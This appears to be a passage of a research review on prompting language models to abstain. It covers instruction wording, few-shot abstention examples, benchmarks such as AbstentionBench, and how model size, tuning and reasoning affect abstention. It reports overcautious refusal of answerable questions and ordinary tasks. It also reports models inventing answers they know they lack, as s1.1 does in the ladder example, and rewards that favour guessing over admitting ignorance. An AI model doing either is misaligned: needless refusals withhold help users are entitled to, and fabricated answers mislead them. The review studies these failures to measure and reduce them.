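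The instruction did much worse on harder questions. Zong and colleagues repeated the comparison on SimpleQA-Verified, a checked set of 1,000 questions chosen because models tend to fail them. With no instruction, GPT-5 mini got 13 of every 100 right and 87 wrong. The plain instruction cut this to 3 right and 13 wrong, a J of about 0.10. The hallucination rate fell by 74 points, but 82 per cent of the answers the model still gave were wrong. Gemini did a little better, with a J of 0.18, and Llama again answered nothing.

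### Taking the longer prompt apart

Zong and colleagues report that the full I-CALM prompt improves on the plain instruction and on confidence ranking, raising J by an average of 28.7 per cent over the strongest alternative at matched coverage. That average combines a fall of 8 per cent for GPT-5 mini with rises of 16 per cent for Gemini and 78 per cent for Llama, the weakest of the three models.

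The full prompt gives 1 point for a right answer, minus 1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know", so a model should answer only when it is more than 70 per cent sure. Surprisingly, when the published results are scored this way, the full prompt does no better than the plain instruction, which doesn't mention points. GPT-5 mini averages 0.34 points per question with the full prompt and 0.45 with the plain instruction, Llama averages 0.21 and 0.40, and Gemini averages 0.37 with both. Declining every question would score 0.40. The full prompt does not get the models to follow its stated scoring, but it is better for users who want more questions answered and mind wrong answers less than the scoring implies.

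To find out what each ingredient contributes, the researchers removed them one at a time for GPT-5 mini on PopQA.

| GPT-5 mini on PopQA | Coverage | Risk | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full I-CALM prompt | 56% | 36% | 0.44 |
| Without the points | 76% | 43% | 0.33 |
| Without the five principles | 68% | 42% | 0.38 |
| Without the confidence figure | 25% | 26% | 0.30 |
| Plain instruction | 29% | 22% | 0.35 |

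Announcing points and stating principles both made GPT-5 mini more cautious, while asking for a confidence figure made it much more willing to answer. Perhaps the model could express doubt through a low number, answering "Lisbon, 0.3" where it would otherwise have declined. Without the confidence figure, the points and principles did worse than the plain instruction, with lower coverage (25 against 29 per cent) and higher risk.

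Whether the prompt offered points for abstaining mattered much more than how many it offered. When the prompt included a request for confidence but not the principles, GPT-5 mini answered 85 per cent of the questions if offered nothing for abstaining and 69 per cent if offered 0.2 points. Raising the offer to 0.8 points lowered that share only to 65 per cent. With the principles included, the same increase raised the share from 59 to 61 per cent, although a larger reward for abstaining should lower it.

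Zong and colleagues also tried extreme values in the version without the principles. When they raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100, the model should have answered only when it was more than 99 per cent sure. But its behaviour barely changed. It kept 91 per cent of its right answers, compared with 90 per cent before, and withheld 47 per cent of its wrong ones, compared with 48 per cent. When they raised the reward for "I don't know" from 0.4 points to 40, the model withheld 78 per cent of its wrong answers and kept 68 per cent of its right ones. It should have withheld every answer, since even a certain one earns only 1 point. The model treated the larger reward as a hint to abstain more, and did not calculate which choice would score best.

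None of the five principles mentions abstaining. They tell the model to tell the truth, treat topics with respect and humility, make no assumptions without evidence, take responsibility for its words, and honour "reason, clarity, and understanding". Each principle on its own, even the last, which is hardly an instruction, lowered GPT-5 mini's risk from 42 per cent to between 37 and 40. All five together lowered it to 36.

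The main question is whether these ingredients improve the model's choice of which questions to answer or only reduce the number it answers. Zong and colleagues plotted risk against abstention for every version of the prompt on GPT-5 mini, and the points lay close to a single curve. They see this as a way for developers to choose an operating point. It also means that, for this model, different wordings mostly lowered risk by reducing coverage, with roughly the same trade-off between the two. Llama was the exception, because the wording did improve its choice of which questions to answer. At the same 45 per cent coverage, its risk was 52 per cent under the full prompt and 57 per cent under confidence ranking.

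The gains were also smaller where the models made fewer errors without the instruction. On TriviaQA, an easier set of questions, Gemini got 8 per cent of its answers wrong both with no instruction and with the full prompt. GPT-4o mini's share of wrong answers rose from 15 to 16 per cent.

### The instruction against a gate outside the model

*Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) compared telling a model to abstain with checking its answers externally, using three older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. One condition instructed the model to abstain when the evidence was insufficient. Another gave no such instruction but put each answer through a gate, a program that blocks any answer that fails a test. A third condition used both, and a baseline used neither.

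The gate computes three scores without using the model's internals. It asks the question three times and measures how much the replies agree, rephrases the question and measures whether the reply stays similar, and counts how many of the reply's content words appear in the supplied text. It blocks the answer if the average of the three scores is below 0.45.

Hintsanen wrote 50 questions in five groups of ten. One group came with a text containing the answer. In the other four, the correct response was to abstain, because the text was empty or irrelevant, two sources contradicted each other, the text was on the right topic but lacked the answer, or the prompt required a confident reply to an unanswerable question.

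| Accuracy on 50 questions (wrong replies) | Baseline | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 62% (19) | 98% (0) | 80% (10) | 98% (0) |
| GPT-4o | 70% (15) | 98% (0) | 82% (9) | 98% (0) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50% (25) | 94% (3) | 76% (12) | 96% (2) |

Accuracy here includes correct abstentions. Since 40 of the 50 questions called for abstention, a program that declined every question would score 80 per cent and give no wrong answers. The gate's accuracy was about the same, while the instruction's was far higher. The instruction worked even with prompts that demanded confidence. Without it, GPT-4o mini had invented answers to half the questions under those prompts.

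When sources conflicted, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o picked one and repeated its claim consistently, in words that appeared in the text. The gate therefore let seven of ten such answers through, while the instruction stopped all ten.

Hintsanen concludes that neither method is enough alone, because the instruction made GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o decline one answerable question each. The test had only ten answerable questions, so each model's 10 per cent rate of over-abstention rests on a single refusal and is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. Combining the two methods did not improve on the instruction alone for either model. It prevented one wrong reply from GPT-3.5 Turbo, but required 22 calls to the model for every question.

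A second test favours the gate more. Hintsanen took 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, and supplied no text with them. With the instruction, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini abstained on all 100, but GPT-3.5 Turbo abstained on only 62. The gate blocked between 98 and 100 for every model. However, Hintsanen counted any answer as a hallucination, even a true one, because there was no evidence for it. The test therefore measures whether a system abstains when it has no evidence, and a program that always abstained would get a perfect score. The gate also has an advantage because one of its three scores is always zero when there is no text to match.

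Both tests concern information missing from a supplied text, which is the easier case, and Hintsanen did not vary the wording of the instruction.

### Permission or a strict order

Anthropic's advice to permit "I don't know" differs from the instruction "answer only if you are certain". To find out which works better, one would test each on the same model and the same questions, with nothing else changed. The available studies cover only parts of this comparison.

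*Prompt-Induced Answer Abstention in LLMs*, an undated project page, reports a test of nine open models on 247 obscure questions drawn from random Wikipedia pages. One prompt specified only the format of the answer, and the other added that the model may leave the answer blank if it does not know. Under the second prompt, 17.4 per cent of the answers that had been wrong under the first became expressions of doubt, compared with 9.5 per cent of those that had been right. The difference of 7.9 percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 3.9 to 11.8, so the permission steered abstention towards errors, though weakly. The effect was largest in Llama-405B and Qwen-72B, which were also the most accurate models, and the project found no evidence of it in OpenAI's open gpt-oss models.

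In Moon's tests of small open models, permission to decline reduced the share of questions answered much more than an order to answer only if more than 75 per cent sure. Similarly, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo each declined less often under the harsher clause on Abstain-QA's PopQA questions. But on the Carnatic and MMLU questions, GPT-4 Turbo, a larger model, declined more often each time the wording became more severe.

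How strong an instruction sounds to a person is therefore a poor guide to how much a model will abstain. One likely reason is that the instructions differ in more than severity. Permission to say "I don't know" supplies the exact words to use, a threshold requires the model to estimate something first, and the extreme clause surrounds its order with threats and repetitions. None of these studies tests such features separately, so they can't show whether "only if certain" fails because of what it demands or how it is worded.

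### What else changes with the wording

Changing only the wording of a prompt can change a model's answers to the same questions. In the I-CALM experiments, telling GPT-5 mini only to make no assumptions without evidence lowered the risk of the answers it gave. But counting forced guesses, 61 per cent of its candidate answers were wrong, against 56 per cent without the instruction. Part of any change in risk may therefore come from different answers. J can hide this because it compares each prompt's abstentions with that prompt's own errors.

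Coverage also changes when a prompt is reworded without changing its meaning. Zong and colleagues multiplied all the points in the full I-CALM prompt by 10, 100 and 1,000, which does not change when answering is the better choice. Coverage went from 56 per cent to 55, 51 and 58 per cent. An irrelevant change can therefore produce a difference of five percentage points between two prompts. Most studies try only one wording for each kind of instruction, and some copy it from earlier work. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which tests systems that read images as well as text, reuses Abstain-QA's threat of imprisonment almost word for word, so any peculiarity of that wording carries over to its results.

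Some of the effect may have nothing to do with admitting ignorance. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) added an option labelled "Unknown" to true-or-false and multiple-choice questions. Replacing the label with a random word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean", changed how often models chose the option by 2.5 percentage points on average and never by more than 6.2. The models seem to have chosen the extra option almost regardless of its meaning, and they could often answer the questions on which they chose it. Abstain-QA shows its fifth option in all three versions, so the presence of an extra option cannot explain the differences between clauses. It could raise the baseline abstention rate, though, and a clause that names the option may make models choose it more often.

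Even text that never mentions abstaining can greatly change how often a model abstains. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave models evidence that did not settle a question, along with a hint at the answer. When the hint was a confident earlier reply from the assistant, Google's Gemma abstained 32 points less often than with no hint. When a user insisted on the hinted claim and asked the model to confirm it, gpt-oss abstained 41 points more often. Part of that rise may come from the scoring, which counted "I cannot confirm this" as an abstention. In real use, an abstention prompt appears alongside this kind of conversation, which may matter as much as the instruction.

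A model that fails under one wording may still be able to tell which questions it can answer. Llama 3 8B declined 99.8 per cent of PopQA questions under the plain instruction, but under the full I-CALM prompt it reached a J of 0.49, higher than either of the stronger models. It therefore had usable information about its own errors that the plain instruction did not lead it to use.

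## Experiments that put examples of abstention in the prompt

If an instruction fails to make a model use the information it has about its own errors, examples might succeed, because they show abstention instead of describing it. But any set of examples contains several patterns that the model could continue.

### Format, share or rule

Suppose a prompt contains ten example questions. Six are about famous people and have real answers, and four are about obscure people and are answered "I don't know". A model might learn only that "I don't know" is an acceptable reply. It might copy the proportion of refusals and decline about four questions in ten, whatever they ask. Or it might learn a rule about which questions to decline, but that rule could be wrong, because "decline questions about obscure people" fits the examples as well as "decline questions you can't answer".

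These explanations make different predictions. If the examples supply only a format, a single example should produce most of the effect, and a sentence stating the permitted reply should work nearly as well. If the model copies the share of abstentions, it should abstain more as researchers mark more of the ten examples "I don't know", and it shouldn't matter which ones they mark. If it learns a rule, moving the "I don't know" labels to different questions should change which questions it declines. The most informative control keeps the questions and the number of abstentions fixed and shuffles the labels. Shuffling should lower J for a model that learned a rule and leave it unchanged for a model that copies the format or the share.

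There is good evidence that prompt format affects abstention. Moon's "I abstain" line cut coverage sharply without a single abstaining example. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* re-asked the questions on which models had chosen an "Unknown" option, this time without that option. The models got about 66 per cent right, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. That is the score expected if they could answer about a third of the questions and guessed the rest. Yet when the researchers asked the models why they had abstained, their responses gave the question being unanswerable as the reason in at least 94.6 per cent of cases. An example that only shows abstention is an option may therefore lead a model to decline questions it could have answered.

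### SelfAware and its three input forms

Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of few-shot abstention in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, using SelfAware, a dataset they built. They collected 2,858 candidate questions from sites such as Quora and kept the 1,032 that three analysts independently judged unanswerable. In a sample of 100 that they sorted by hand, the most common kinds were matters of taste, open scientific questions ("Are we alone in the universe?") and philosophical puzzles. The rest were about imagined futures or were math problems that gave too little information to solve. They added 2,337 similar-looking questions with known answers from three existing datasets.

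Twenty models received the questions in three forms. The direct form was the question alone. The instruction form told the model that if a question was unanswerable or unknowable, "it is appropriate to say, 'The answer is unknown.'" The in-context form replaced this instruction with six worked examples, three answerable and three unanswerable. Each unanswerable example included a short explanation ending "Thus, the answer is unknown."

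The researchers measured success with an F1 score, which combines the share of questions the model called unknown that were unanswerable with the share of unanswerable questions that it called unknown. A program that replied "unknown" to everything would score about 47 per cent on the full dataset.

Scores rose with model size in all three forms, most clearly with examples, from ada, the smallest GPT-3 model, to davinci, the largest. Examples improved davinci's score by 27.96 per cent over the bare question. They also narrowed the gap between davinci, which had no instruction tuning, and the instruction-tuned versions. This fits the idea that examples show a model what format to use, since a model without instruction tuning has more need of that. GPT-4 did best without examples, scoring 75.47 per cent in the instruction form on a sample of 100 questions. Two human volunteers averaged 84.93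 per cent.

The human comparison is weaker than it looks. The volunteers' published figures fit a sample in which 69 of the 100 questions were unanswerable, compared with 31 per cent of the full dataset. Replying "unknown" to every question in such a sample would score about 82 per cent.

The scoring may also have favoured the prompts with instructions or examples. A program counted a reply as uncertain if part of it closely resembled one of 16 stock sentences, including "The answer is unknown." Both the instruction and the examples taught the model to use exactly that sentence, so some of the improvement may come from uncertain replies being easier to detect.

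SelfAware also can't show whether a model recognizes the limits of its own knowledge. Yin and colleagues assumed that models knew the answers to the answerable questions because the answers are in Wikipedia, but GPT-4 got only 42.64 per cent of these questions right and the older text-davinci-001 got 10.61 per cent. A model that declined the answerable questions it didn't know would have lost marks. The three unanswerable examples in the prompt, about alien civilizations, nuclear war in 2050 and a school trip with an unstated number of teachers, closely resemble the test questions, so a model could do well by learning what such questions look like.

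### Changing the instruction and the examples together

Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, used answerable factual questions, mainly from SimpleQA. They call abstention on questions beyond a model's knowledge "knowledge-aware refusal", and wanted a measure of it that stays the same when a prompt only makes a model more cautious. To test the measure, they wrote four prompts with ten examples each.

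| Intended refusal rate | Instruction, paraphrased | Examples marked "UNANSWERED" |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Answer only if you are confident; otherwise return "UNANSWERED" | 0 of 10 |
| Normal | You are cautious and may return "UNANSWERED" when unsure | 1 of 10 |
| High | Make reasonable guesses but don't speculate; return "UNANSWERED" if not very confident | 4 of 10 |
| Highest | You are very cautious and prefer "UNANSWERED" to risking a wrong answer | 6 of 10 |

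(The exact shares varied by model and dataset.)

The wording closest to "answer only if certain" is in the prompt meant to produce the fewest refusals, alongside ten answered examples. "Only if you are confident" sounds stricter than "may return 'UNANSWERED' when unsure", and the third prompt invites guesses. The instructions don't get steadily stricter down the table, but the share of unanswered examples does rise steadily, so the examples probably account for much of the effect. The experiment can't confirm this because the wording and the examples changed together. Separating their effects would require testing each of the four instructions with each of the four shares, for a total of sixteen prompts.

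The examples also gave the models little chance to learn when to abstain, because the researchers chose the labels to produce a set share of "UNANSWERED" answers, whether or not the model knew the answer. One example asks in what year Baleka Mbete became Deputy President of South Africa. Its answer is "UNANSWERED" in the prompt for the highest refusal rate, but "2008" in a prompt that forbids refusals. The answer to a question about a book by the artist Anselm Kiefer changes in the same way.

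### Measuring knowledge-aware refusal

After each run, Pan and colleagues asked the model the refused questions again, using the prompt that forbids refusals. They could then sort all the questions into four groups: refused and wrong when forced to answer, refused but right when forced to answer, answered and wrong, and answered and right.

From these counts they estimate the Refusal Index, the rank correlation between how likely the model is to refuse a question and how likely it is to answer it wrongly. The index is 1 if the model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if the two are unrelated.

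Neither probability can be measured from a single reply, so the calculation assumes that each question has two hidden scores, one for the tendency to refuse and one for difficulty. Both scores are normally distributed, with a correlation ρ between them. The model refuses when the refusal score passes a cut-off set by the observed refusal rate, and errs when the difficulty score passes a cut-off set by the observed error rate. The researchers then find the ρ that makes the four observed counts most likely and convert it to a rank correlation with the formula (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2).

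In the earlier example, the model would get 60 of 100 questions right if it answered them all, and it abstains on 30. Prompt A made it abstain at random, so ρ and the index are both 0. Prompt B made it withhold 25 wrong answers and 5 right ones, which gives a ρ of about 0.81 and an index of about 0.80, compared with a J of 0.54.

The index can stay the same when one prompt makes a model refuse far more often than another, whereas the maximum of J depends on coverage. If a stricter prompt made the same model refuse 90 questions, J could not exceed 0.17, but the index could still be 0.80, because the model might have ranked the questions the same way and only lowered its cut-off for refusing.

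The index changed little as the refusal rate changed. The table shows the change on SimpleQA from the prompt with the fewest refusals to the prompt with the most, as a percentage of each model's average over the four prompts.

| Model | Refusal rate | Accuracy on answered questions | Refusal Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | +93 | +37 | +6 |
| "Qwen2-35B" (probably Qwen3-235B) | +95 | +12 | −19 |
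| Qwen2.5-72B | +43 | +50 | −7 |
| Qwen3-32B | +54 | +48 | +14 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +204 | +96 | +42 |

The published average change in the index is 7 per cent, but rises and falls partly cancel in that figure. The average is 18 per cent if the signs are ignored. That is still small compared with the changes in refusal rate, and the index does not change in a consistent direction across the first four models. Gemma is the exception, but its index rests on very few correct answers because it got only about 5 per cent of the questions right overall. Its published confidence interval (−0.07 to 0.19) also does not include its estimate of 0.25.

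Pan and colleagues conclude that prompting a model to be more cautious does little to improve knowledge-aware refusal. All five models became more accurate on the questions they answered, but this was because they answered fewer questions, not because they had become better at choosing which to answer.

The index assumes a normal distribution, which fitted the data better on average than three alternatives. This is a weak check, because once the refusal and error rates are fixed, only one of the four counts can vary, and a formula with one adjustable number can usually match it. The researchers also ran a better check, asking each question 100 times and using the share of refusals as a direct estimate of the refusal probability. Across models, the index had a correlation of 0.85 with a measure of selection based on those samples.

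### Adding one unanswerable example

*Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (Sinha and McDonald, 2026) kept the instruction fixed and changed only the examples. It tested 13 models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 614 questions about 104 radiology reports. Doctors wrote the questions without seeing the text of the reports, and 154 of the questions had no answer there. The models had to copy the answer from the report or mark the question unanswerable.

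The researchers tested the models with no examples, then with two answerable examples, and then with the same two plus an unanswerable one at the end. The unanswerable example pairs a question about gallbladder stones with a report describing a stone in the bile duct of a patient whose gallbladder had been removed.

| Average of 13 models | No examples | Two answerable | Two answerable, one unanswerable |
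|---|---|---|---|
| Declined, of unanswerable questions | 82.5% | 82.9% | 85.7% |
| Declined, of answerable questions | 11.7% | 10.5% | 14.2% |
| J | 0.709 | 0.724 | 0.715 |

The unanswerable example made the models decline more of both the answerable and unanswerable questions, and J fell slightly. The example seems to have made the models more likely to decline in general, and it didn't teach them a better rule for when to decline. It also didn't supply a missing format, since every prompt already told the models how to mark a question unanswerable.

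Sinha and McDonald also found that the new example led the models to decline 272 answerable questions that they had answered before. The withdrawn answers had not been clearly weaker than the ones the models kept. On a scale from 0 to 1 for word overlap with the doctors' answers, the withdrawn ones had averaged 0.70 and the kept ones 0.75, a difference that chance could explain. Three-quarters of the withdrawn answers had scored at least 0.5. But the models also gave 55 fewer false answers to unanswerable questions, with LLaMA 4 Scout accounting for 34 of that reduction.

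The researchers also tried keeping a model's answer only if enough of the other 12 models had answered the same question. With no examples in the prompt, this cut false answers by 4 percentage points and raised the share of answerable questions declined by only 1 point, which shows that the models' own choices of what to answer could be improved. The method needs 13 model calls per question, so it is hardly a practical substitute for adding one example to the prompt.

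The experiment tested a single unanswerable example, always in third place. Some of its effect may come from adding a third example of any kind, or from placing it last. The questions were about supplied texts, not facts the models had to remember.

### The number, order and choice of examples

The order of the examples could well matter. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) found that GPT-3 tended to predict labels that were common in the prompt and labels that appeared near its end. In one test, three-quarters of the examples had a positive label but the last was negative, and nearly 90 per cent of the model's predictions were negative. If newer models behave the same way, placing an "I don't know" example last would make them abstain more than placing it first.

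Later studies disagree about how much the share of examples with each label matters. *BiasICL* (2025) tested models that read both images and text on medical diagnosis. With the number of examples fixed, the share of positive predictions rose almost in line with the share of positive examples. But *Beyond Performance* (2024) found that uneven labels had little effect on Llama 2 and Mistral 7B unless the imbalance was extreme, while the choice of particular examples mattered a great deal. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) reports that larger and instruction-tuned models favoured the most common label less. These studies used ordinary labels such as "positive" and "negative", so they are only indirect evidence about "I don't know". They still suggest caution about the baseline prompt in fine-tuning studies, which has five answered and five refused questions, because that even split is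 arbitrary.

The number of examples can matter even when the share of refusals among them is constant. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) placed between 0 and 20 refused requests before an ordinary task that the model should have carried out. These refusals concerned safety, not missing knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly refused 0 per cent of the ordinary tasks with no examples, 9.2 per cent with five and 14.8 per cent with twenty. Qwen3-30B never went above 0.9 per cent. Every example was a refusal, so a model that copied the share of refusals would have refused every task, and no model came close to that.

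The choice of example can have a much larger effect. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (2025) tested four different examples, one per prompt. In one set of results, the abstention rate was 8 per cent with one example and 73 per cent with another, but J, calculated from the published figures, was 0.10 for both. In another set, J ranged from 0.08 to 0.24, so a well-chosen example may sometimes also improve selection. A developer would need to try more than one example to know which of these cases applied.

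### Examples from the model's own errors

Researchers could choose abstaining examples the way they choose training data for fine-tuning, by labelling the questions a model gets wrong "I don't know".

The closest evidence comes from Lee, Atreya and colleagues (2023), in *Crafting In-context Examples according to LMs' Parametric Knowledge*, who chose examples by whether the model could answer them but included the correct answer with every example. They gave Llama 2 13B six examples, of which it had previously answered none, half or all correctly. On two tests of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy was 72 and 63 per cent with the examples it had got wrong, and 79 and 69 per cent with those it had got right. On school mathematics problems, these two sets did about equally well. The mixed set did best on all three tests.

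Lee and colleagues suggest that showing a model answers it doesn't know may encourage it to invent answers. Replacing those answers with "I don't know" might remove or even reverse this effect, but their experiment included no abstentions. A direct test would compare examples built from questions the model itself gets wrong with examples built from questions another model gets wrong, keeping the number and share of abstentions the same. Both sets would look equally hard, so a higher J with the model's own errors would be good evidence that it had learned to decline questions it could not answer, not just ones that looked difficult.

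## Comparisons across model sizes, training stages and kinds of question

Studies of whether larger or more heavily trained models are better at saying "I don't know" measure how often a model abstains when the prompt doesn't mention abstaining, or how much an abstention prompt changes that rate. A model can do badly on only one of these measures. Llama 3 8B answered nearly every PopQA question without an abstention prompt and almost none with one, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still answered 70 per cent with the prompt. Most research on size and training covers only unprompted abstention.

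### Six reasons to abstain

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. They took 17 of the datasets from earlier work and made the other three by deleting the background information from maths and science problems. They sorted the questions into six scenarios. The table gives a shortened or paraphrased example of each scenario and, for the questions that call for abstention, the share on which Llama 3.1 8B abstained with no special prompt.

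| Scenario | Example | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Stale | What is the audience score of the newest season of a running TV series? | 95% |
| Underspecified intent | When did "we" last miss the college basketball tournament? | 82% |
| Answer unknown | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? | 79% |
| Subjective | Who is the most innovative inventor alive? | 73% |
| Underspecified context | A counsellor advised Betty and James. Which of them wants to study science? | 69% |
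| False premise | When did George Orwell write *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*? | 53% |

A model also counts as abstaining here if it asks which team "we" refers to, points out that Orwell didn't write the book, or lists several inventors and says that the choice is a matter of opinion.

Kirichenko and colleagues mainly report recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained, which is the first half of J. They also report precision, the share of a model's abstentions that were on such questions. Precision was close to 1 on most datasets, so the models' main fault was answering questions they should have abstained on.

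Another language model, Llama 3.1 8B, decided whether each reply was an abstention. The researchers labelled 300 replies by hand, used half to develop the judge and half to test it, and found that it agreed with the human labels 88 per cent of the time. It missed about one abstention in six. Its prompt included the dataset's label for whether the question called for abstention, with a warning that the label might be wrong. Including the label could have biased borderline verdicts towards it and made every model look a little more selective than it was.

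None of the six scenarios in AbstentionBench tests an ordinary fact that one model has learned and another has not, so high recall on the benchmark shows only that a model detects defective questions.

### Size and tuning

The next table gives average recall for models built on Llama 3.1. The Instruct models are Meta's own chat versions. The Allen Institute for AI trained Tulu 3 from the same base models and released a checkpoint after each training stage.

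| Average abstention recall | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 0.44 | 0.49 | – |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Tulu 3, after supervised tuning | 0.43 | 0.57 | – |
| Tulu 3, after preference tuning | 0.53 | 0.67 | – |
| Tulu 3, after reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 0.66 | – |

A fifty-fold increase in size changed the Instruct models' recall by two points, and Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that scale has almost no effect. Among the Tulu models, however, the 70B model abstained 14 or 15 points more often than the 8B model at every training stage, so the effect of size depended on how the models were tuned. The best models in the study, large and small, score between 0.64 and 0.71, with Qwen 2.5 32B at the top and GPT-4o just behind it. Good tuning seems to bring a small model up to about this level, and extra size doesn't take a model past it.

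Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, also found only weak gains on AbstentionBench as models grew from 4 to 32 billion parameters. They suspect that mislabelled questions are part of the reason, since wrong labels limit the score any model can reach. But *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports no steady gain with size on other sets of unanswerable questions, so the labels can't be the whole explanation.

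Models of similar size can differ greatly in how often they make up answers. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test built from a knowledge graph (a database of entities and the relations between them), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each gave acceptable descriptions for 38.8 per cent of the questions. Llama made something up for 30 per cent and declined the rest, while Gemma made something up for 58.7 per cent and declined under 3 per cent. *KGHaluBench* interprets the equal scores as equal knowledge, but Llama may have declined some questions it could have answered. *PhantomBench* (2026), which asks about things that don't exist, also found a large gap between the Llama and Gemma families, with hallucination rates of 7.3 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and 73.3 per cent for Gemma 3.

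Older studies did find trends with size, but in opposite directions. F1 scores on SelfAware rose from the smallest GPT-3 model to the largest. In *From Loops to Oops* (2024), the share of invented answers to questions with no correct answer rose from about 15 per cent in models with under a billion parameters to over 30 per cent in larger ones. Both studies included very small models, which fail differently. In *From Loops to Oops*, the small models mostly repeated themselves, while the larger ones were fluent enough to invent something new. Neither trend is much help in choosing between models of 8 and 70 billion parameters.

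### From base model to chat model

*Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compares models before and after tuning on a test called UnknownBench. The researchers took made-up names for such things as animals, medicines and sports, mostly from an online fantasy-name generator, and put them into question templates alongside real names. They added an existing set of questions with false premises, and a set of real search queries with a noun replaced by an invented word. Each set has answerable counterparts. J is the difference between the refusal rates on the unanswerable and answerable questions.

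| | Refused, answerable | Refused, unanswerable | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B base | 7.1% | 7.4% | 0.00 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 10.1% | 25.5% | 0.15 |
| Llama 2 13B base | 6.7% | 7.1% | 0.00 |
| Llama 2 13B chat | 13.4% | 30.9% | 0.18 |
| Llama 2 70B chat | 9.4% | 25.1% | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B base | 6.2% | 7.7% | 0.02 |
| Mistral 7B instruct | 17.5% | 53.8% | 0.36 |
| Claude 2 | 8.1% | 43.1% | 0.35 |
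| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.7% | 51.7% | 0.43 |
| GPT-4 | 12.1% | 65.1% | 0.53 |

The base models rarely refused questions, and did so equally often whether or not the questions were answerable. The open models refused unanswerable questions more often than answerable ones only after tuning, which also led them to refuse a few more answerable questions. These models date from 2023, and their scores are now only of historical interest.

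In Llama 2 chat, the one family that Liu and colleagues tested at three sizes, J changes as little with size as it does for Llama 3.1 in the newer benchmark. GPT-4's lead is not clear evidence that larger models do better, because OpenAI has not published the model's size and outsiders cannot separate the effect of size from that of tuning, which differed from Meta's.

The two benchmarks disagree about base models, which refused about 7 per cent of the unanswerable questions in Liu and colleagues' benchmark and abstained on 44 to 49 per cent in AbstentionBench. Part of the gap must come from the scoring. Liu and colleagues searched the replies for words of apology, denial or doubt, so a reply such as "leopards don't have wings" could go uncounted, whereas the AbstentionBench judge accepts any caveat or correction. A lenient judge may also count a base model's rambling continuation as an abstention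 if it never settles on an answer. The questions differ as well, because an invented word gives a model less to object to than a story with an obvious gap in it. The models also differ, since Llama 3.1 is a newer generation than Llama 2.

In the Tulu checkpoints, supervised tuning, in which the model imitates sample replies, left average recall unchanged at 8B and raised it by 8 points at 70B. At 8B, it raised recall for most scenarios but sharply lowered it for questions with missing context, perhaps because the training data contained few examples of them. Preference tuning, in which the model learns to favour the better of two replies, added 10 points at both sizes.

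Kirichenko and colleagues caution that some of these gains may come from Tulu's familiarity with similar questions. Its training data include part of CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should not simply carry out, and seven subsets of AbstentionBench's questions come from the same collection.

In the last Tulu stage, which is reinforcement learning on checkable answers, mostly maths, recall fell by 2 points at 8B and 1 point at 70B. These drops would be too small to take seriously on their own, because the judge errs 12 per cent of the time. But Li and colleagues also found that recall fell in all four models they tested before and after such training. Without an abstention prompt, it fell by 2.0 points in Qwen3 14B, 3.3 in Qwen3 8B, 3.8 in Qwen3 4B and 17.2 in Llama 3.2 3B.

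One would expect this from their reward. A correct answer earned 1 point, and putting the final answer in the required format earned 0.2. A guess in the right format therefore scored at least as well as an admission of ignorance even if it was wrong, and far better if it was right. OpenAI describes the same incentive for scoreboards, but here it directly shaped the model's weights.

The same maths training also changed how Qwen3 4B handled conflicting sources. Li and colleagues tested it on questions with several retrieved passages. After the training, its accuracy rose from 68 to 77 per cent where the passages agreed, but its rate of correct abstention fell from 42 to 32 per cent where they conflicted with no consensus. Before the training, the model also declined many questions it should have answered, so the fall in correct abstention is not entirely due to worse judgement.

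### Reasoning models

Reasoning models get much more reinforcement learning of this kind, or learn from the output of models that did, and they write out a long chain of thought before answering. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two with the ordinary chat models they came from. DeepSeek R1 Distill had a recall of 0.46, against 0.66 for Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 had 0.43, against 0.71 for Qwen 2.5 32B. The average drop, which the researchers describe as 24 per cent, is 24 percentage points, or about a third of the original level. Both reasoning models were among the three most accurate on answerable questions.

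In one example of this failure, the researchers gave s1.1 only the final question of a calculus problem about a ladder sliding down a wall. The question asks how fast the top of the ladder is moving when it is 3 metres up. Almost at once, s1.1 wrote in its chain of thought that the problem gave neither the ladder's length nor the speed of its base. It then tried a length of 5 metres, because textbooks often use it, then other lengths, then worked backwards from the four answer options. Nothing fitted, and it answered 6√2 metres per second.

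The judge found many more abstentions when it read the chain of reasoning as well as the final answer, so doubt expressed in the reasoning was often missing from the answer. More room to reason didn't increase abstention. When the researchers raised s1.1's limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), its accuracy improved, but its recall stayed level on one maths dataset and fell on another.

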